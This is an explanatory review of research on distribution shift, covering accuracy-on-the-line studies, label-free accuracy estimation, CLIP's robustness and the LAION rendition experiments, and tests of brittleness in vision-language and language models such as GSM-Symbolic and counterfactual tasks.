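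They found the same pattern in over 400 networks trained on satellite images, with a spurious link between region and label and a label noise rate of 0.5. Among networks that fitted the noisy data perfectly, those with higher accuracy in distribution had lower accuracy out of distribution. Without label noise, the correlation was positive. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

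Memorising wrong labels does this damage because a network can fit a mislabelled image only by using details that have nothing to do with the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that gives each of n nuisance features a weight between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features randomly with spread σ, and on average lowers the classifier's score by γ per unit of weight. Suppose that no input has a score above C before the shift, and that C is at most nτγ. The shift then turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

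Γ = n · (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, twenty nuisance features lower the score by 1 on average, which is too little for the theorem to apply. A hundred lower it by 5, which makes Γ = 4.5 and the probability of an error at least 98.9%. Each feature has a small weight, but the shift moves them all in the same direction, so their effects add up.

In a simulation with a constant rate of label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. These experiments show that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse, but not that it often does. The researchers added the noise and the spurious correlation themselves, and a noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than one would expect in a carefully labelled dataset.

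The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also be curved. Sanyal and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues that found a curve under shifts between subpopulations. In an invented example, three networks score 60%, 90% and 98% on a majority group and 50%, 40% and 75% on a minority group. If the majority group makes up 90% of the ID test set, their ID accuracies are 59%, 85% and about 96%. If the OOD test set contains only the minority group, OOD accuracy falls and then rises as ID accuracy increases. This could happen if networks first learn a shortcut that suits the majority and only later learn the intended rule.

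### What a good fit can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the regularity of the line on the usual test sets doesn't show that networks rarely rely on spurious correlations, because the spurious correlations in those sets don't change in a way that would lower the accuracy of a network relying on them.

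Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand, to explain the problem. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs. Network A uses only the background and scores 90% in distribution, while Network B uses the animal's shape and scores 85% on any set of photographs. On a new test set where 88% of the backgrounds match, A scores 88% and B scores 85%, so higher ID accuracy still goes with higher OOD accuracy and A seems the better network. B does better only if the share of matching backgrounds falls below 85%. If it falls to 20%, A scores 20% and B still scores 85%.

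Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (the strong positive correlation across models between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data) disappears. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives one such condition: the correlation between the spurious features and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are unsuited to testing whether a model avoids spurious correlations.

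Stanford HAI describes a model that was meant to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube would not expose this reliance, even if models' accuracy on it closely followed a linear trend with their accuracy on familiar data.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is still a good guide to choosing a model when a new shift resembles those on which ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are linearly related. The absence of this linear relation doesn't prove that a test exposes shortcuts, because random pixel noise can also destroy it. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, but a benchmark also needs a known spurious correlation that changes. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such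 as a pandemic, that change such correlations in real data.

OOD accuracy can also rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set while falling on part of that set. If a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on seven tenths of the images but lowers it from 70% to 60% on the rest, overall accuracy still rises from 70% to 74%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search widely used test sets for such parts. They found subsets, some containing more than half of the images, in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, with correlations as low as −0.9.

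A search designed to find negative correlations can produce some by chance, so it matters whether the subsets make sense. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found sensible subsets in chest X-ray data, where models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart).

### Estimating accuracy without labels

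Measuring OOD accuracy requires labels for the new data, which a hospital that has just bought a scanner may not have. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. They compute the agreement between two networks, the share of inputs to which both give the same answer. The observed agreement in the previous section does require labels, because it counts any two wrong answers as a match, even if they differ.

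Baek and colleagues measured agreement, or how often two networks make the same prediction, and plotted ID agreement against OOD agreement for many pairs. On six of their eight main shifts, ID and OOD accuracy were linearly related, and agreement followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17 and the camera-trap photographs, both relations were weaker. A user can therefore fit a line to the agreement of many pairs, check that it fits well, and use it to estimate a network's OOD accuracy from its known ID accuracy. Baek and colleagues report a mean error of at most 2% for their algorithm on datasets where the pattern holds. The match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks, and nobody had predicted it from theory.

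Estimates of OOD accuracy from the agreement lines tend to be a little too high. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the fitted agreement lines give a higher OOD accuracy than the accuracy lines on all six shifts. The difference is 0.7 to 2.0 points on five of them and 4.4 points on the sixth, one of the CIFAR-10 reproductions.

Overestimates can be much larger when networks share a shortcut. Two networks that both tell cows from camels by the background will agree on nearly every photograph, including a cow on sand that both call a camel. Their agreement stays close to 100% even if their accuracy falls to 20%. No method that uses only unlabelled data can rule this out, because it must give the same estimate for two test sets that contain the same images but have different correct labels, although the true accuracies differ. Any such method therefore has to assume something about the shift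 or the networks.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well such assumptions hold in *ODP-Bench* by applying ten prediction methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. They measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, where a rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was perfect and −1 means it was exactly reversed. The table compares agreement with a confidence-based method, which finds a confidence threshold on familiar data and estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs above it.

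| Test set | Shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| CelebA | Worst subgroup | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Worst subgroup | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

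Most methods predicted accuracy well on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on most, but did much worse on natural shifts. On Camelyon17, choosing networks by the accuracy predicted from agreement would tend to select the worse ones. A user could have detected this problem with Baek and colleagues' check, because agreement on familiar data and agreement on unfamiliar data are not linearly related on Camelyon17.

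The worst results came from subpopulations with strong spurious correlations. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, and networks tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues then tested five methods on single categories of another dataset, which are also subpopulations but lack a strong spurious correlation, and the failures disappeared. But even a high rank correlation has limited value, because a method can rank models perfectly while overestimating the accuracy of every one.

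Some researchers instead predict errors directly. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict which texts a classifier would get wrong, then ranked domains by the predicted number of errors. They tested this on tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 product categories. Large language models were the best error predictors, but the rankings were not always reliable. They were more reliable when the true accuracies were far apart and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's actual ones, but a user can't check either condition directly without labels.

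A small labelled sample gives a guarantee that these methods can't. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 randomly chosen examples from the new distribution are enough to estimate a fixed model's accuracy to within about 6 percentage points with 95% probability, whatever shortcuts the model has learned.

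## Did training on web-scale data make image models robust?

Training on web-scale data made image models far more accurate on many test sets where networks trained on ImageNet had done poorly. On drawings and paintings, most of the gain came from having such images in the training data, so the gain is weak evidence that the models handle unfamiliar images better. For other distribution shifts, the evidence is mixed.

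The debate began with CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021. They trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with its caption. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes N images and their N captions, and the model has to work out which caption belongs to which image. If s(x, c) is the similarity between the numbers for image x and those for caption c, the model gives caption cᵢ the probability

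exp(s(x, cᵢ)/τ) / [exp(s(x, c₁)/τ) + … + exp(s(x, c_N)/τ)]

The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If three captions have similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to an image and τ is 0.05, the first gets a probability of about 67%. Contrastive learning adjusts both parts to raise the probability of the true caption.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a caption the user writes for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the class with the most similar caption. This requires no training on ImageNet labels. CLIP had high effective robustness, meaning that its accuracy on shifted test sets was well above the level expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

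In 2022, Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), Fang's group found that the training distribution was responsible, while the number of images, the captions and the contrastive loss mattered little. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness even if their architectures and loss functions differed. Later work by Xue and colleagues suggests that rich captions do help somewhat. Fang and colleagues did not say which property of the data made the difference. Training on varied photographs might have given CLIP features that also work for drawings, or its training data might have included many drawings.

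### Removing duplicates, then a whole style

In 2023 Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues made the first attempt to decide between these explanations. They took about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed those that closely resembled images in six ImageNet test sets. A CLIP model trained on the rest still did well on the test sets, so near-duplicates could not explain its robustness.

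This filter left most drawings in place. A pencil sketch of a violin doesn't duplicate any test image of a cat, but it may still teach a network how pencil sketches depict objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the filtered images, more than 11 million, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics. The 2023 study had removed copies of test images but not other images in the same style, whose presence in the training data is called domain contamination.

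To remove the whole style, they needed a classifier that could sort millions of images. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that preserved fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained several classifiers on these labels, then chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set were classified correctly.

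Such a strict threshold rejects many usable images. The classifiers identified only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set, and they left nearly two thirds of LAION unassigned. The rest formed two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. LAION-Natural probably still contains a few renditions, which would help a model trained on it to recognise others, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of removing renditions.

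The test sets also needed cleaning. DomainNet, another collection used in the study, sorts images of the same classes by style. In a sample of 1,000 images from its photographic part, 111 were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their classifiers to the test sets and kept only images that clearly belonged to the intended domain. This left 15,847 images in ImageNet-R, about half the original set.

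They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size. The table gives their average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
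| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. All four models learned from captions with the same loss and classified images without ImageNet labels, so these shared features cannot explain the difference. The result supports the second explanation for the original CLIP's robustness on drawings.

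The gap was nearly as large on the original test sets, at 22.0% against 40.7%, so it does not come mainly from the strict cleaning, which kept only the most drawing-like images and could have made the test harder. The filter may also have changed which objects appear in the training data, as well as their style, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this. Such a change is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the photographic test sets contain largely the same classes and accuracy on them did not fall.

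An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance, which is at most 0.5% with 200 or more classes, so a network can learn something about drawings from photographs. In a second experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photographic training sets of different sizes. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. They had probably learned much of what is needed to recognise a drawn object, such as the arrangement of its parts, from photographs, and so needed fewer drawings to learn to use it without texture. But per image, renditions raised accuracy on renditions much more than photographs did.

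They also varied the share of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed. It is unclear which mixture gave the best overall accuracy. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, and the other results don't show which is correct. An equal mixture is at the edge of both ranges.

The experiment is narrower than its conclusion that domain generalisation "remains unsolved". On shifts among photographs, such as ObjectNet's unusual poses, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural was about as robust as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data, so renditions weren't the source of CLIP's robustness to those shifts. That robustness may come from web photographs showing more poses and backgrounds than ImageNet does, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not test this because they did not remove unusual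 poses from the training data.

The experiments were also limited in scale. The models were small, and the largest training set had 57 million images, while many later models trained on billions. Across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, the model trained without renditions consistently had about 40% of its counterpart's accuracy on most rendition test sets. This consistency makes a sudden change at larger sizes less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

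### Distortions meant to be absent from the web

The other way to test a web-trained model is to leave its training data alone and invent images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues did this in 2025 with *LAION-C*, which applies six distortions to ImageNet photographs at five intensities:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
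- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The task is to choose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat or chair, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept images. They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. In each of 11,400 trials, a student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five intensities and includes ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, for comparison.

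| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 98.6% |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and far outperformed them on the last three. Averaged over all six, the model EVA scored 67.5%, against 47.0% for the average person. A few years earlier, people had done far better than networks on distorted images. But models and people still made different mistakes. Error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than expected by chance, was below 0.5 for every model and in the same range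 as for older networks.

One reason may be that models use the background. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify the image from what is visible around the object. For example, a patch of water suggests a boat even when the boat is hidden. Using the background is a useful ability, but it is a shortcut, and the resulting accuracy doesn't show that a model recognises distorted objects.

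Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images still contain enough information for a correct answer. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model, whose average score was 57.3%, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Accuracy also rose on stickers and geometric shapes, but the size of those gains is uncertain because the reported averages don't match the paper's own breakdown by intensity.

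The test is therefore largely solvable, at least for a network trained on it. Training on the distortion raised the model's accuracy on vertical lines by about 42 points, which gives a measure of how brittle it was before. The model was that brittle on an unfamiliar distortion even after training on two billion captioned web images.

### Are the distortions really unfamiliar?

High scores on LAION-C are evidence of robustness to new images only if the images are new to the models. Li and colleagues give three arguments that the images are new, but none is conclusive.

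A search of LAION easily found images similar to the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as blur and noise. This is good evidence that web-trained models were trained on images like those in ImageNet-C, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of LAION-C. LAION may well contain images resembling some of LAION-C's distortions too, because photographic mosaics and glitch art are both popular online.

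They also argue that models' lower accuracy on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C suggests that LAION-C lies further from the training data. But images can be hard for other reasons. A photograph with nine tenths of the object covered would be hard however many such photographs a network had trained on, and people find these images hard too. Inferring unfamiliarity from difficulty also makes high scores hard to interpret. A model's score of 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard could mean that the model generalises very well or that the distortion was already familiar.

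The last argument uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of two image sets' features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This measure does not depend on a model's accuracy, but it compares whole collections, so a kind of image that is rare in a large collection hardly affects it. A set of sketches would probably also be far from LAION, which is mostly photographs, yet LAION contains at least 16 million renditions, and the experiments above showed how much they matter.

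Even if every distortion is new, the results do not show that web data caused the improvement. The two best models, both versions of EVA, were pretrained on merged datasets of roughly 30 and 38 million images, far fewer than LAION's billions. A smaller CLIP model pretrained on two billion LAION images averaged 36.4%, while a similarly sized model trained on the larger, 21,000-class version of ImageNet averaged 47.1%. These models also differ in design, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that web-scale data are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score.

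EVA's training method may partly explain its results. Its developers hid parts of each training image and trained the network to fill in the missing content, which is good practice for recognizing objects behind stickers and shapes. A search of the training images wouldn't reveal this exposure to partly hidden images because the hiding happens during training. But the method can't fully explain the results, since BEiT-v2, which was trained in a similar way, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

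### Vision-language models

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on about 40,000 yes-or-no items about common objects in everyday and street photographs. Each item asks whether the image contains a certain object, and a second question asks whether it does *not*, so a model gains nothing by always saying yes.

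Accuracy fell sharply on items classed as hard OOD cases. GPT-4o went from 92.0% on ordinary items to 65.1%, Gemini from 91.1% to 63.5%, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision from 92.7% to 66.3%, and InternVL2.5-8B from 91.7% to 58.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard items to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items to 78.1%.

How much these drops show about distribution shift depends on how Lin and colleagues chose the items. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the image. An item counted as hard if both models gave the correct name a low score or ranked another name above it. The justification is that a perfectly trained contrastive model would give image x and text c the score

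s(x, c) = τ · log[p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c))] + b(x)

where b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm is high when the text and the image occur together more often than chance would predict. A low score therefore means that people rarely use the word in captions for such images. Captions for a street scene seldom mention a distant bicycle, for example, even though training data may contain countless street scenes with distant bicycles.

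The hard items are therefore objects that are missing from captions, often because they are small, peripheral or oddly shaped. Failing to recognize them is a real weakness, and would be dangerous in a self-driving car, but it can happen with familiar kinds of images. As with ImageNet-A, selecting items that some models get wrong also guarantees that similar models will score low, and several of the tested systems use a version of CLIP to process images.

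For open models, Lin and colleagues offer separate evidence that the items are OOD. They estimate that these models' training data has little overlap with items selected by the same rules. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they treat the fall in accuracy itself as evidence that the items are OOD, which is circular if the fall is also used to show how the models handle OOD data.

A test can avoid part of this problem by changing the image and keeping the question the same. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) does this with a broad set of visual distortions at different severities. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared such distortions with irrelevant but meaningful content, which they added to pictures from mathematics and general knowledge tests using an image-editing model. People checked that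 the correct answers stayed the same, which left 506 questions.

The study focused mainly on reasoning models, which are trained further to write out long reasoning before they answer. Under 20 ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, these models behaved much like the models they were built from. On general questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 73.0% to 60.7%, and Vision-R1, a reasoning model based on it, fell from 73.7% to 60.8%.

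All six reasoning models lost more points to added distractions than the Qwen models they came from. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, and its five reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. Some of these differences are small, since the 2.8-point gap between the two Qwen3 models is only 14 questions. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.6.

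Wrong answers also mentioned the distraction far more often than right ones, 53% against 9% for GPT-5. This fits with models reasoning from the irrelevant content, although they may also mention more of the picture when a question is hard. The original questions come from public test sets, so models may have seen some in training, and part of the drop could come from disrupting memorised answers. The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

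### Coverage and extrapolation

Web-scale training could improve accuracy on a shifted test set in two ways. The training data may include images like those in the test (coverage), or the model may handle kinds of images it never trained on (extrapolation). The LAION-Natural experiments show that coverage accounts for most of the gain on drawings and paintings. Nobody has yet separated the two effects for unusual poses and backgrounds. The best evidence for extrapolation is the progress on LAION-C, but it is unclear how new the distortions are, and web data may not be the cause of that progress.

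For many users the difference doesn't matter. Someone sorting a collection of cartoons needs a model that recognises cartoons, whether or not it trained on a million of them. CLIP is more reliable at that task than a network trained only on ImageNet.

The difference matters when some inputs are of kinds not found on the web, such as scans from a new medical device or pictures from a factory's own sensors. Suppose model A is right on 60% of inputs of any kind, while model B is right on 85% of inputs of the kinds it trained on and 30% of the rest. B is the better choice only if more than about 55% of the user's inputs are of the kinds it trained on. B would score higher on a public test made of web images, but without access to B's training data, the user may not be able to tell which of their own inputs are of those kinds.

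## How is brittleness measured in language models?

Researchers measure a language model's brittleness by changing a task that the model does well and seeing how far its accuracy falls. To interpret the fall, they have to argue that the changed task is unfamiliar to the model, which is difficult because developers seldom disclose the training text. A test that has been on the web for a year may well be in that text, along with its answers, and this contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by training models from scratch on synthetic data, but researchers testing a commercial model have only indirect methods.

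### Testing on other datasets

In an older method, researchers fine-tune a model on one dataset and test it on others for the same task. For example, they might train a model to classify product reviews as positive or negative (sentiment analysis), then test it on tweets. BOSS, a 2023 suite of such tests, covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxicity detection.

The method suits models that learn a task mainly from the fine-tuning data. It reveals less about current large models, which people mostly use without fine-tuning and which were probably pretrained on reviews, tweets and much else. Datasets can also differ in their labelling rules. If one group of annotators labels "It does the job" as positive and another labels it as neutral, a model that learned the first rule will lose accuracy on the second dataset. This drop in accuracy is due to concept shift, so it doesn't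 show brittleness.

### Changing names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems from 2021, so contamination is a particular worry. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with variable names and numbers, then generated 50 variants of each. The variants need the same steps as the originals, so a model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the variants. The table shows results for four of the 25 models they tested. The last column shows results on a harder version with an added irrelevant clause.

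| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse on the variants. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the drop, and hypothesised that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

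Accuracy also varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. GSM-Symbolic presents this variation as significant, but it is unsurprising. If each set had 100 independent questions, each with a 79% chance of a correct answer, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 4 points across sets, and Gemma2-9B's was 3. The variation does show that the model's success depends on the particular names and numbers, as it would for any solver that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

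The drop in score from the original questions to the variants is also uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that both scores are subject to chance. On 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score of 85% by 7 points either way, which is more than Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they make different assumptions, but accepted that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

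A better analysis uses the fact that each variant shares a template with an original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted this model to the answers of 20 of the open-weight models, whose parameters are public:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·V + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, uₜ is how easy template t is for the model, and β₁ is the effect of using a variant. If β₁ is −0.5, for example, a model with a 90% chance of answering the original correctly has about an 85% chance of answering the variant correctly.

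Długosz and colleagues found a significant effect in 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, so some of the effects are probably real. In five of the eight models, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Two of those formats had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 has a load of 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a load of 5.4. Mirzadeh and colleagues had kept the number ranges close to those in the originals, and had checked that two models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Even so, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant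 after controlling for numerical load.

These results undermine most of the original claim about names and numbers. Some small models from 2023 and 2024 do seem to lose accuracy on the variants, partly because of arithmetic, but GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points even in 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* may also contain some mistaken entries, because it reports the same accuracy on the variants, 74.6%, for Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 61% and 74% respectively on the originals.

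### Adding an irrelevant clause

The drops were far larger when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause did not generally restore their accuracy.

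Such a clause may not be irrelevant, since people usually mention something for a reason, and a reader might think that the small kiwis shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that tested this explanation. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

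On all 945 usable questions, the drops were about as large as in the original study. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since GPT-4o was also tested in the original study, the progress of newer models can't fully explain the difference. Ambiguous clauses probably caused much of the original drop.

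The replication has weaknesses too. With 117 questions and an accuracy of around 95%, the margin of error is at least 4 points, so a small real drop could go unnoticed. The filter may have removed the most tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. The two models that audited the clauses also agreed poorly on which to keep (κ = 0.32), with one keeping 12% and the other 36%.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study either. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and asked for the current cost. o1-preview calculated last year's cost instead.

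Logic puzzles avoid this ambiguity because a researcher can prove that a rule has no bearing on the answer. *QMFOL* (2026) describes puzzles with up to 20 such distractor rules. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4-High and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less accuracy than the other models as distractors were added. A control on Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, showed that the added length had little effect, so the distractor rules caused most of its drop in accuracy.

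*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on puzzles that needed only four steps of deduction but included irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and some, including phi-4-reasoning-plus, qwen3.5-9b and gpt-oss:20b, still answered every puzzle correctly with 128. But the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Training a model to reason at length therefore does not guarantee that it will ignore distractors.

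*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy falls and reasoning gets longer as distractors become more similar to the question. Longer distractors do not have the same effect on reasoning length, which suggests that models treat distractors similar to the question as useful information. The large drops in accuracy that clearly irrelevant clauses caused in 2024 have shrunk or vanished, but some models from 2025 and 2026 still lose accuracy when distractors are numerous or closely related to the question.

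### Changing a convention

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one convention changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* to test whether a model has learned a general procedure or only its most common version. Their simplest example is two-digit addition in bases other than 10.

In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second place from the right stands for nine. The last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, also adds up to nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 25, 62 is 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is 100 in base 9. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that the solver carries at nine instead of ten.

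A model might give the wrong answer because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension control, a much simpler question whose answer also changes under the new convention. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9. The table shows results for GPT-4 when told to think step by step, except on the control for the logic task, which had no such instruction.

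| Task and changed convention | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a Python program does, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects on a map, with the compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100.0% |

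GPT-4 usually passed the control, so misunderstanding the convention can't explain most of these drops. The control doesn't rule it out completely, because naming the next number requires at most one carry in most cases, while a sum may need two, and a model that understands a convention in a short question may lose track of it in a long answer. Other models often failed the control. Claude got only 47.5% of the base-9 control questions right, so its score of 0.9% on base-9 sums is weaker evidence of how well it can add.

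The changed task may also be harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and bases 11 and 16 need letters as extra digits. But such difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) than in base 9 (38.6%), because base 8 requires more carrying. Base 8 is also more common in computing. Wu and colleagues think people could adapt to the new conventions given enough time, but they did not test this.

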